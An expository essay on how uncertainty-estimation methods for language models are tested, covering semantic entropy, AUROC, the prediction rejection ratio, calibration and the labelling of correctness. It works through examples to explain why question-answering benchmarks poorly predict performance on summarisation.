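# Testing uncertainty methods for language models on summarisation and other tasks where correctness is hard to check

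## How an uncertainty method is tested

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token from a probability distribution that it computes from the preceding text. Its false sentences tend to read as smoothly as its true ones. An uncertainty method gives each output an uncertainty score, which should be higher when the output is more likely to be wrong. These scores can be used for selective prediction. For example, a hospital or bank that has a model summarise its documents could pass on the summaries with low scores and hold back the rest or send them to a person for review.

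Whether a given method is good enough for that is an empirical question, and the usual test has four parts. A model produces outputs, say one summary for each of a thousand news articles. The uncertainty method scores each summary. Separately, a correctness function labels each summary as right or wrong, or grades its quality. This function can be a string match, a measure of word overlap with a human-written reference, a trained model, another language model or a person. A statistic then reduces the two columns of numbers to one figure for how well they agree. He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Text Summarization?*, draw the same scheme for summaries, and Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, write it as a correlation:

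$$\xi = \mathrm{Cor}\big[(u_1,\dots,u_N),\,(r_1,\dots,r_N)\big]$$

Here $u_i$ is the uncertainty score of output $i$ and $r_i$ is an indicator of risk, usually whether the correctness function labels the output wrong. The correlation is between ranks because uncertainty is not expected to rise linearly with risk.

The final score depends on all four parts of the test, so changing the summarisation model, the correctness function or the statistic can change the score even if the uncertainty method stays the same. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 159 papers in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* and criticise researchers for often leaving the correctness function implicit, then comparing results that rest on different ones. They count 146 papers that test against correctness and only 11 that test against what they call grounding. Grounding includes whether the source text supports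 the output, so it comes closest to one of the things a reader wants from a summary.

### Where the scores come from

The methods that need the least computation use probabilities that the model computes anyway. The probability of a whole output $y$ for an input $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, $P(y\mid x)=\prod_l P(y_l\mid y_{<l},x)$, and the simplest uncertainty score is one minus that product. This score rises sharply with length. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, an output of 10 tokens has a probability of about 0.35 and an output of 100 tokens about 0.00003. Perplexity removes this effect by averaging the log-probability over the tokens, and it is about 1.11 in both cases. But as Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty*, averaging amounts to assuming that uncertainty does not depend on length, which is only sometimes roughly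 true.

Other methods run the model several times on the same input and compare the outputs, on the theory that consistent answers are more likely to be correct. Some use a crude measure, the average word overlap between pairs of outputs, while others count how many different meanings the outputs express. Some of these methods need only the generated text, so they also work on commercial models whose internals are not public. Running the model several times takes more computation than generating a single output.

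Researchers can also ask the model to judge its own answer. In P(True), they show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and record the probability the model gives to the word "True". With stated confidence, the model writes out a figure such as 80%. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) class both as reflexive methods in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*.

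Density-based methods measure how far an input is from the training data. They fit a distribution, typically one or more Gaussians, to the model's internal vectors for training texts, and give a high uncertainty score to an input whose vector lies far out in that distribution. Vashurin and colleagues describe them as good at spotting inputs unlike anything in training. This differs from spotting a bad output on a familiar kind of input. The methods also need access to training data, which users of most commercial models do not have.

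A newer and now large group of methods, which Liang and colleagues map in detail, uses the model's hidden states or its attention weights (the numbers that govern how much each token draws on earlier ones). Most of these methods train a small extra model, a probe, to predict a label such as correctness. Researchers then use the correctness function both to train the probe and to test it. A probe fitted to the quirks of one word-overlap measure may do well on a test built from the same measure for reasons that have little to do with uncertainty.

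### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, is one of the methods that sample and compare answers. It is based on the fact that a model can be uncertain about how to word an answer without being uncertain about its meaning. The model's token probabilities can be split between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" just as they would be between two different answers.

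The calculation goes in three steps. The first is to sample a number of answers to the same question. The second is to group the answers that have the same meaning. Kuhn and colleagues do this with a smaller model trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Two answers go into the same group if each follows from the other, given the question. The question has to be part of the comparison, because the bare word "Paris" asserts nothing without it. (Against 300 hand-labelled cases this grouping was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.) The third step is to add up the probabilities within each group and take the entropy of the group totals,

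$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,\ln p(c\mid x),$$

where $c$ runs over the groups. Entropy is zero when one group has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads.

Their example is the question "What is the capital of France?". Suppose the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The three answers mean different things, so grouping them by meaning changes nothing and the entropy is $-(0.5\ln 0.5+0.4\ln 0.4+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.94$. Now suppose the answers are "Paris" (0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) and "London" (0.1). Ordinary entropy is still 0.94 because the probabilities haven't changed. But "Paris" and "It's Paris" now form one group with probability 0.9, so semantic entropy is $-(0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.33$.

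Semantic entropy describes the spread of answers to a question, whereas the correctness function labels one particular answer, so the test pairs that answer's label with a number computed from all the answers. Semantic entropy also measures only disagreement, so it is zero if every sample contains the same wrong answer. More careful grouping cannot fix this, and a test will rightly count it as a failure.

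### AUROC and the cut-off

AUROC, the most common statistic in these tests, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a term from signal detection.) It is easiest to understand as a count over pairs. With $\mathcal{C}$ for the correct outputs and $\mathcal{I}$ for the incorrect ones, and in the form that *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) gives,

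$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}||\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\Big[\mathbf{1}(u_i>u_c)+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}(u_i=u_c)\Big].$$

A pair in the right order counts as one, a tie as one half. A perfect method scores 1 and a random one 0.5.

AUROC works well when outputs are either right or wrong. Summaries usually get a grade instead, so somebody has to choose a cut-off above which a summary counts as correct, and that choice can change the AUROC. Suppose an uncertainty method ranks five summaries from least to most uncertain, and their quality grades in that order are 0.8, 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. The ranking is decent but not perfect, because the best summary comes second and the 0.4 comes before the 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, three summaries are correct and two are incorrect, which makes six pairs of one correct and one incorrect summary. Five of these pairs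 are in the right order, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. With a cut-off of 0.7, the 0.4 and the 0.6 are both incorrect, so their order no longer matters and AUROC is 1.

A second method orders the same summaries as 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6. It places the two best summaries correctly but gives the highest uncertainty to the 0.6 summary, which should come third.

| Cut-off for "correct" | Correct / incorrect summaries | AUROC, first method | AUROC, second method |
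|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 4 / 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 3 / 2 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 2 / 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.85 | 1 / 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The first method does better at the two lower cut-offs, the methods tie at 0.7, and the second does better at 0.85, even though the summaries and scores are the same throughout. The cut-off determines which mistakes count, because AUROC does not depend on how a method orders outputs on the same side of the cut-off, or on how bad a bad output is.

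The same thing happens with real data. In *Uncertainty in Language Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, answer more than 11,000 trivia questions. They graded the answers by ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference. Negative log-likelihood (a form of sequence probability) looked worse than the other methods when the cut-off for a correct answer was below 0.2, and better than all of them when it was above 0.8. Kuhn and colleagues had used 0.3 in their tests. Huang and colleagues see no principled way to choose the number, and treat turning grades into yes-or-no labels as a separate stage of the test. I think that is right, because the choice has its own consequences.

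### The prediction rejection ratio

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) uses the grades directly. It imitates selective prediction by withholding the most uncertain outputs a few at a time, measuring the quality of those that remain, and comparing the result with what the best possible order and a random order would give.

He and colleagues compute it from risk, meaning one minus quality. For the first method above the risks are 0.2, 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7, in order of rising uncertainty. The running totals are 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.0, and their mean is 0.94. The best order, from highest quality to lowest, gives a mean of 0.88. A random order adds the average risk of 0.4 at each step, so its totals are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, with a mean of 1.20. (In practice He and colleagues average over 1,000 shuffles.) PRR is the share of the possible improvement over random order that the method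 achieves:

$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{0.94-1.20}{0.88-1.20}=\frac{-0.26}{-0.32}\approx 0.81$$

A value of 1 means perfect order, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means a user would do better to withhold summaries at random. The second method gets 0.69.

Not everyone computes PRR this way. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), a paper on software that turns sentences into graphs of their meaning, uses the mean quality of the $k$ least uncertain outputs, the ones that remain once a user has withheld the rest,

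$$Q_k=\frac{q_{(1)}+q_{(2)}+\dots+q_{(k)}}{k},$$

where $q_{(1)}$ is the quality of the least uncertain output, $q_{(2)}$ that of the next, and so on. As the user withholds more, $k$ falls and $Q_k$ traces a curve, and PRR then compares the areas under the curves for the method, the best order and a random order. Vashurin and colleagues also work with the average quality of what remains. Papers differ again on how much of the curve to include. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) covers all of it, and gives the empty set at the far end a quality of one, which adds the same amount to all three areas and cancels out. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) stops at 50%, on the grounds that few real users could afford to discard more than half of their outputs, and *ReDAct* (2026) stops there too.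 *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) stops at 10% on one dataset and 30% on another, to match how often hallucinations occur in each.

These look like details. On the five summaries they are enough to reverse the result:

| How PRR is computed | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cumulative risk | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Mean quality of what remains, whole curve | 0.79 | 0.82 |
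| The same, withholding at most 50% | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| The same, withholding at most 30% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Averaging over the remaining summaries gives a lot of weight to the last one or two, which the second method ranks correctly. Running totals give more weight to the larger sets, where the second method's misplaced 0.6 lowers its score more. Stopping early counts only the first summaries removed, and the second method removes the wrong one first. Using only five summaries exaggerates these differences, and the versions should usually give closer results on a test set of thousands. Still, PRRs from different papers are not comparable until the reader has checked that both papers define PRR the same way.

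PRR is mainly worth using instead of AUROC when output quality is graded rather than labelled yes or no. With yes-or-no labels and no ties, the cumulative-risk version of PRR is exactly twice the AUROC minus one, because both depend only on where the incorrect outputs fall in the order. At the cut-off of 0.5, for example, the first method's AUROC of 0.83 corresponds to a PRR of 0.67.

The PRR also doesn't show how much a user gains from withholding summaries, because it divides by the best possible gain. Huang and colleagues point out that without some such correction, every method looks good on a strong model. If all the summaries have a quality between 0.9 and 1.0, so do those that remain, whatever the order of withholding. If the five qualities in the example were closer together, at 0.58, 0.59, 0.54, 0.56 and 0.53, the PRR would still be 0.81, but withholding summaries would gain a user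 only a tenth as much. A high PRR can also go with a set of summaries that are all poor. Reports should therefore give the mean quality before and after withholding as well.

### Calibration

AUROC and PRR depend only on the order of the scores. Multiply every score by a hundred and both stay the same. A user who wants to know how likely this particular summary is to be wrong needs the values to mean something, and that property is calibration: among outputs with a stated confidence of 80%, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which Huang and colleagues write as

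$$\mathbb{E}_C\big[\,|P(\text{correct}\mid C)-C|\,\big],$$

with $C$ for the confidence. In practice researchers sort outputs into bins by confidence, and in each bin compare the average confidence with the share of correct outputs.

A method can be well calibrated without being able to tell good outputs from bad. If a model is right 60% of the time, a method that assigns 60% confidence to every output has a calibration error of zero but is useless for deciding which outputs to withhold. Liang and colleagues also raise this case. A good calibration figure therefore cannot make up for a missing AUROC or PRR, or vice versa.

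Many uncertainty methods cannot be tested for calibration without modification, because the test needs a number between 0 and 1. P(True) and stated confidence fall in that range, but negative log-likelihood and semantic entropy can take any value from zero upwards. Kuhn and colleagues give a further reason for preferring AUROC over the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between a stated probability and what happened. Using the Brier score on free text would require the total probability of every way to express the correct answer, which nobody can compute.

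One workaround is to convert uncertainty scores into expected quality. Vashurin and colleagues do this with a curve that never reverses the order of the outputs, fitted on a separate set of outputs whose quality is known. They then measure the mean squared difference between expected and actual quality, so graded summaries don't need a cut-off between correct and incorrect. This requires graded outputs, and the conversion is only as good as the correctness function that graded them.

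Huang and colleagues propose rank-calibration, which requires higher uncertainty to go with lower average quality but does not require scores to be probabilities. For any output, the share of outputs with lower or equal uncertainty should match the share whose expected quality is at least as high. The rank-calibration error measures how far a method departs from this. It needs no cut-off and accepts scores on any scale, but it only assesses order, so a user still cannot read a score of 2.3 as a chance of error.

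Most published methods have been tested only on how well their scores rank correct outputs above incorrect ones. Of the 146 papers in the survey by Liang and colleagues that test against correctness, 81 report only ranking statistics.

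## Why question answering is the usual test

Most tests of uncertainty methods use short factual questions with known answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues list how 14 papers from 2020 to 2025 tested their methods. The list is their own selection, not a systematic survey. Eleven of the papers use question answering, and ten of those use nothing else.

| Task | Papers | How the papers decided what was correct |
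|---|---|---|
| Question answering only | 10 | Word overlap (4), LLM judge (3), both (2), word overlap and a trained model (1) |
| Question answering and summarisation | 1 | Word overlap and a trained model |
| Translation | 2 | Word overlap (1), people (1) |
| Fact verification | 1 | People |

The two papers that relied on people to judge correctness both used tasks other than question answering. Medical researchers have also used question answering. *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health* compares semantic entropy with perplexity on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, using question-answer pairs from the membership exams for British obstetricians and gynaecologists.

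### What makes it convenient

A question like "What is the capital of France?" has one expected answer, a word or two long. Grading an output is therefore close to a yes-or-no decision, which a program can make by comparing strings. A text can be summarised acceptably in many ways, and summaries vary in quality by degree, so comparing strings isn't enough to grade them.

Kuhn and colleagues say they tested semantic entropy on question answering because a ground truth is easier to establish there, without expensive human evaluation, than in "more nebulous tasks like summarisation". Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) make the same choice for much the same reason in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They add that even people find it hard to judge correctness objectively in summarisation and translation. If they are right, paying for more human labels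 would only partly solve the problem.

Automatic labelling still takes far less human work than labelling by hand. Kuhn and colleagues labelled about 16,000 answers automatically for their largest model and checked 400 of them by hand. Santilli and colleagues needed 1,800 human judgements to label 450 answers, because four people judged each one. LLM judges are also cheap for question answering, because they read a short text and write little more than "yes" or "no". Ielanskyi and colleagues put the cost of all the judge calls in their experiments at about $40.

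When answers are easy to label, a test can include more questions and so measure a method's performance more precisely. If a model gets half the questions wrong and a method's AUROC is near 0.8, the standard error of that AUROC is about 0.03 with 200 questions and 0.005 with 8,000 (assuming normally distributed scores). Many published methods differ by only a few hundredths, so 200 labels are often too few to tell them apart.

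Short answers also suit semantic entropy. Its grouping step works well on pairs like "Paris" and "It's Paris", but two good summaries of the same article will usually land in different groups, because each mentions some detail that the other omits. If all ten summaries sampled for each article land in separate groups with equal weight, the entropy is $\ln 10\approx 2.3$ for every article, so the method cannot rank the articles by uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues hoped their work would eventually extend to summarisation, but thought this would probably require better ways of identifying paraphrases first.

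### The experiments that set the pattern

The 2023 experiments by Kuhn and colleagues became a template for later work. They used Meta's openly available OPT models, now far out of date, in sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. The models answered about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, which the models had to answer without a source text. CoQA consists of conversations about a paragraph of text, which the models were given.

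For each question, they marked one main answer correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference answer was above 0.3, and they computed the uncertainty from ten further samples. By that rule, the largest model answered 50.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 82.4% of the CoQA questions correctly.

Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. It works because the model's samples tend to vary more in meaning when its main answer is wrong. On TriviaQA, ten samples expressed an average of 1.89 different meanings when the main answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. On CoQA the averages were 1.27 and 1.77. Counting the meanings without using their probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.66 on CoQA.

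The lead over the best alternative was modest. Length-normalised entropy, which averages log-probabilities over tokens without accounting for meaning, reached 0.80 and 0.75. P(True) did much worse, but Kuhn and colleagues could only run a weaker version than the original, with a smaller model and ten worked examples in the prompt instead of twenty.

They checked several of these steps by hand. The grouping step was right more than 90% of the time in the main check, but its accuracy depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the samples are. At a temperature of 1.5, many CoQA answers were nonsensical strings of words from the paragraph, and the grouping was right only 61% of the time in a check of 100 cases. Length-normalised entropy did better than semantic entropy at that temperature. The main results use a temperature of 0.5, which gave the best AUROC.

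Kuhn and colleagues also read 200 answers from each dataset to check whether the ROUGE-L rule labelled them correctly. The rule agreed with the human judgement on 96% of the TriviaQA answers and 89% of the CoQA answers. They call both figures high, but the CoQA figure is a concern because only about 18% of the CoQA answers were labelled incorrect. If most of the labelling errors were correct answers that failed the overlap rule, more than half of the CoQA answers labelled incorrect were in fact correct. In the same worst case, the share for TriviaQA would be about 8%.

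Finally, they changed the rule for what counts as correct and computed everything again:

| Rule for "correct" | Dataset | Answers correct | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, length-normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L above 0.3 | TriviaQA | 50.6% | 0.828 | 0.802 |
| ROUGE-L above 0.5 | TriviaQA | 45.6% | 0.835 | 0.810 |
| Exact match | TriviaQA | 39.4% | 0.828 | 0.808 |
| ROUGE-L above 0.3 | CoQA | 82.4% | 0.767 | 0.753 |
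| ROUGE-L above 0.5 | CoQA | 76.6% | 0.738 | 0.729 |
| Exact match | CoQA | 64.6% | 0.675 | 0.673 |

The choice of scoring rule hardly affects the result on TriviaQA, even though exact matching rejects more than a fifth of the answers that the loosest rule accepts. On CoQA, exact matching lowers the AUROC of semantic entropy by 0.09 and shrinks its lead from 0.014 to 0.002. Kuhn and colleagues say exact matching is too strict for CoQA because its answers are longer and can be worded in more ways. That seems a fair explanation, but CoQA answers are still short. If a little more freedom in wording makes the result this sensitive to the scoring rule, results on paragraphs of free text should be much more sensitive.

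### Full sentences and an LLM judge

A year later, the same group returned to the question with chat models in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Nature*). The paper focuses on only one kind of wrong answer, confabulation, which is a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets might sometimes give the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D, in response to the same prompt.

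The researchers took 400 test questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). Six models answered them: three LLaMA 2 models from Meta, two Falcon models and one from the French company Mistral. In the main experiments, the researchers told the models to answer in "a single brief but complete sentence", and the answers averaged 96 characters. In a second version, they told the models to use the shortest possible phrase.

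Farquhar and colleagues counted a short-phrase answer as correct if its F1 score, the standard SQuAD measure of word overlap with the reference, was above 0.5. They report that this rule fails for full-sentence answers, which always overlap too little with a short reference. So for those they gave GPT-4 the question, the reference and the model's answer, and asked whether the two answers meant the same. They also checked automatic verdicts against human ones. GPT-4 gave the best results of the options they tried, and they used it for all the sentence-length experiments.

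Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe trained on the model's hidden states. The margin was much wider than in 2023, and semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. Some of the change probably comes from the longer answers, which can vary more in wording, because entropy without grouping counts that variation as uncertainty.

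Farquhar and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, because the labels also include misconceptions that the model repeats each time, which the method is not meant to catch. Their argument is sound if the labels themselves don't favour the method. For a user who wants to avoid wrong answers of any kind, 0.79 is the method's actual score rather than a lower bound.

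### How clean the labels are

String matching worked tolerably well in 2023 partly because the answers were so short. ROUGE-L, in its usual F1 form, combines the share of the answer's words that match the reference with the share of the reference's words that match the answer. For a one-word reference and an answer of $n$ words that contains it, the score is

$$\mathrm{F1}=\frac{2\cdot\frac1n\cdot 1}{\frac1n+1}=\frac{2}{n+1}.$$

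If the reference answer is "Paris", the answer "It's Paris" scores 0.67. "The capital of France is Paris" has six words and scores 0.29, so it counts as wrong under the 0.3 rule. A correct answer of 16 words, about the average sentence length in the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, would score 0.12. The rule can also accept wrong answers. If the reference is "1 October 1998", the answer "1 October 1997" shares two of three words and passes with 0.67.

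This problem has grown because chat models tend to answer in full sentences. Santilli and colleagues found that ROUGE-L scores depend heavily on the length of the answer, and that the best cut-off varies with the dataset and with how wordy the model is. Counting only how much of the reference appears in the answer avoids penalising extra words, but it also passes an answer that offers Paris, Rome and London when only one is correct. Very short references cause another problem with ROUGE-2 and BLEU, which compare runs of words. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that widely used implementations return zero whenever either text is shorter than the run, which is two words for ROUGE-2 and four for BLEU. Most references in these datasets have one or two words.

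An LLM judge handles wordy answers better, but it still depends on the reference answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues had several judges label answers to TriviaQA questions, then read the 15 questions on which the judges disagreed most. Most had obvious faults. One asks what kodkod, margay, oncilla and caracal are all types of, and its reference answer is "(Wild) at", evidently a damaged copy of "wild cat". Another asks who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year". A third reads, in full, "A Tale of Two Cities?" For a question about the actor Donald Sutherland, the list of accepted answers includes several names for a Scottish county. Because these questions were not a random sample, they don't show how common such faults are in TriviaQA as a whole, but they suggest that looking at where judges disagree is an easy way to find them.

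For some questions, it is unclear whether an answer is correct even when the reference answer is sound. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the model's samples said 1998 and others said 1 October 1998. The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so semantic entropy was high even though the model was not confused about anything a reader would care about. An equally strict judge would mark "1998" as wrong if the reference gave the full date. The method would then get credit for predicting an error that was only a difference in precision.

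Another difficulty is that strong models make few mistakes on the older datasets. Four instruction-tuned models from 2024 got between 92% and 96% of the answerable SQuAD questions right when Ielanskyi and colleagues gave them the passages along with the questions. At 96% accuracy, a test of 400 questions yields 16 wrong answers. The standard error of an AUROC near 0.8 is then around 0.055, compared with 0.02 if half the answers were wrong. Mislabelled answers also make up a larger share of the "incorrect" ones as the number of real errors falls.

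Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages from every dataset because the models otherwise made too few errors to study. This also changes the task, since SQuAD was built to test reading and without the passages it tests memory. A question written for a particular passage may also have no definite answer without it. Researchers can also get more errors by using weaker models or harder questions. For example, in experiments by Ielanskyi and colleagues, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters got a quarter of the TriviaQA questions wrong.

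### Comparing methods and predicting performance elsewhere

Question answering may be a good way to compare methods even if it is a poor guide to how they perform on other tasks. The comparisons are fairly convincing when the differences are large. Farquhar and colleagues report an average lead of about 0.09 over the nearest competitor across six models and five kinds of question, which occasional faulty reference answers are unlikely to explain. Leads of 0.01 or 0.02 are less reliable, especially as the choice of correctness function can change which method comes first.

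There is little evidence that results on question answering carry over to other tasks. Even within question answering, a modest change in the questions can affect how well a method works. Averaging over tokens made a large difference to entropy on CoQA and none on TriviaQA, which Kuhn and colleagues attribute to the longer and more varied answers in CoQA. Farquhar and colleagues found that their probe did worse when the training and test questions came from different datasets than when they came from the same one. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared methods on question answering, code and text written to fixed constraints. They found that the rankings differed between tasks and concluded that no single method suits all of them.

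Uncertainty methods may also work differently on summaries because the model is given the source text. When a model answers trivia from memory, it often fails because it hasn't learned the answer, and its guesses then tend to vary from sample to sample. A model that misreads a source while summarising it may make the same mistake each time, which a method based on disagreement would miss. Of the two datasets in the 2023 experiments, CoQA is closer to summarisation because the model is given the paragraph, and semantic entropy did worse on it. It's unclear how much this result shows, since the CoQA labels were also less accurate.

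Farquhar and colleagues expect adapted versions of their method to bring similar advances in summarisation. They did test it on paragraph-length biographies, by splitting each one into single claims and turning the claims into short questions. This makes the task resemble question answering, where the method was already known to work, but it leaves open how to judge the text as a whole.

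## What counts as a correct summary, and why varied summaries need not be wrong

A summary can go wrong in several largely unrelated ways. It is unfaithful if it contradicts its source or adds claims the source doesn't support. Even a faithful summary can be factually wrong if its source is mistaken. A summary can also leave out important content (poor coverage), and its sentences can connect poorly (poor coherence) or read badly individually (poor fluency).

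He and colleagues sort the 31 quality measures in their benchmark under similar headings: consistency (their word for faithfulness), relevance, coherence, fluency and an overall grade. They define relevance as whether a summary contains only the important information in its source. Taken literally, that definition penalises including unimportant information but not leaving out important information, so it covers only half of what makes a good selection.

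### One source and four summaries

Take this invented report of a medical trial:

> Researchers gave 200 people with high blood pressure a new drug and 200 others a placebo for twelve weeks. Average blood pressure fell by 12 points with the drug and by 11 with the placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. Nine people on the drug dropped out because of dizziness.

Here are four summaries of it, with verdicts that assume the report itself is accurate:

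| | Summary | Faithful | True | Gives the main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | Researchers compared a new blood pressure drug with a placebo. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wrong number | In a twelve-week trial with 400 people, blood pressure fell by 12 points with a new drug and by 11 with a placebo, which could be chance. Nineteen people on the drug dropped out because of dizziness. | No | No | Yes |
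| Unsupported | A new drug lowered blood pressure about as much as a placebo did. High blood pressure raises the risk of a stroke. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading | Blood pressure fell by an average of 12 points in people who took a new drug for twelve weeks. | Yes | Yes | No |

All four summaries are coherent and fluent, so a test that graded only those qualities would leave an uncertainty method no differences to predict. A test of faithfulness would pass the misleading summary and fail the unsupported one, even though a reader would learn whether the drug works from the unsupported summary and get the wrong idea from the misleading one.

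The definition of "correct" can change an uncertainty method's AUROC from 1 to 0. Suppose a method ranks the summaries, from least to most uncertain, as thin, misleading, unsupported, wrong number. If "correct" means faithful, the first two are correct and the last two are incorrect, so AUROC is 1. If "correct" means that the summary gives the main result, only the last two are correct, so AUROC is 0.

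Scoring a summary by its share of correct claims can also reward it for saying little. The wrong-number summary makes about six checkable claims, five of them right, so it scores 83%. The thin summary makes one correct claim and scores 100%. *Towards Agents That Know When They Don't Know* (2025), which tests a system that summarises tables of patient data, reports three figures for each summary: the number of claims, the share that are correct and the share that are useful for the task. This is a sensible way to keep a short, safe summary from looking like a good one. However, the paper tests its uncertainty score only against the share of correct claims, so the results don't show whether a low score also goes with a rich or useful summary.

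Scorers can mistake omission for invention. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) compares ordinary summaries of single documents with 100-word summaries that each cover a group of documents. A judge grades both kinds out of ten, and a high hallucination grade means the summary invents nothing. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, the completeness grade fell from 8.06 to 4.05 with the short format, as one would expect. But the hallucination grade also fell, from 10.00 to 3.63, and the faithfulness grade from 9.08 to 3.75.

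The judge compared each 100-word text with a reference of about 450 to 600 words, so each text had to leave out most of the reference. *Preserving What Matters* attributes the fall in the hallucination grade to those missing details. Some of the fall could reflect real hallucinations, since combining documents gives a model more chances to mix them up, but three other models also showed large falls. With such labels, an uncertainty method would score well largely by predicting how much a summary leaves out.

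Even faithfulness can be ambiguous. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) adds a third verdict for summary sentences that a checker cannot clearly call faithful or unfaithful. Some assert nothing definite, such as fragments or questions. Others merge details about different people or things, or reorder information so that its significance seems different. A summary of the trial that opens with the nine people who dropped out may contain no false statement but still suggest that dizziness was the main finding.

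Two careful people can therefore disagree about a verdict without either having made a mistake. *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a way to tell such disagreements from errors. Four annotators labelled 500 items according to whether one text follows from another, and gave a reason for each label. They then judged all 1,933 pairs of label and reason, including their own, without knowing who had written which. Two different labels for the same item could both be accepted in this round. The items weren't summaries, but the procedure should also work for summaries because faithfulness depends on the same relation between texts. It is laborious, though, since the second round alone took 7,732 judgements, or about 15 per item.

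### Four targets, and another meaning of "faithfulness"

Liang and colleagues use the word "target" for the property that an uncertainty score should predict. They find four targets in the literature, and some papers in their survey use more than one:

| Target | What it means | A question about the trial summary | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The output matches a known right answer | Does it agree with a reference summary? | 146 |
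| Grounding | The source supports the output, and the model relied on the source | Does the report give the number who dropped out, and did the model take it from there? | 11 |
| Underspecification | The input lacks a single clear, valid answer, or is unlike the training data | Does "summarise this" settle what to include? | 3 |
| Faithfulness | Signs of the model's own uncertainty or reasoning agree | Does its stated confidence fit how much its samples vary? | 6 |

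By "faithfulness" they mean that a model is consistent with itself. A model that states 90% confidence in a wrong number and repeats that number in nine out of ten samples would do well on this target. They classify what this report calls faithfulness under grounding. However, they also use the established term "faithfulness hallucination", in which "faithfulness" has its usual sense, for an output that conflicts with its context.

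Grounding covers both whether the source supports the output and whether the model relied on the source to write it, and one can be true without the other. If the trial report had included the sentence about strokes, it would have supported that sentence even if the model had written it from memory. Liang and colleagues note that most grounding methods aim to detect whether the model relied on its source, while the tests label only whether the source supports the output. The difference matters most when a source departs from common knowledge, because a model that writes from memory will then get things wrong.

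None of the four targets corresponds to coverage. Comparing a summary with a reference will partly reflect coverage, but the resulting score also reflects wording and factual errors. The misleading summary of the trial would fully meet the grounding target.

### Why disagreement is a poor sign of error in summaries

Deciding on a meaning of "correct" still leaves a difficulty with the uncertainty methods that treat disagreement between samples as a sign of error. Suppose a model writes five one-sentence summaries of the trial:

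- Blood pressure fell by about the same amount with a new drug and a placebo.
- Four hundred people took part in a twelve-week trial of a blood pressure drug.
- Nine people dropped out of a drug trial because of dizziness.
- Blood pressure fell by 11 points in people who took a placebo.
- Half the people in a blood pressure trial took a placebo.

All five are faithful, but no two of them entail each other, so the grouping step of semantic entropy puts each in its own group. With equal weights, the entropy is $\ln 5\approx 1.61$, the maximum for five samples. If the model instead writes the incorrect summary "Nineteen people dropped out because of dizziness" five times, there is only one group and the entropy is 0, the minimum. A user who withheld summaries with high semantic entropy would therefore withhold the faithful summaries and publish the incorrect one.

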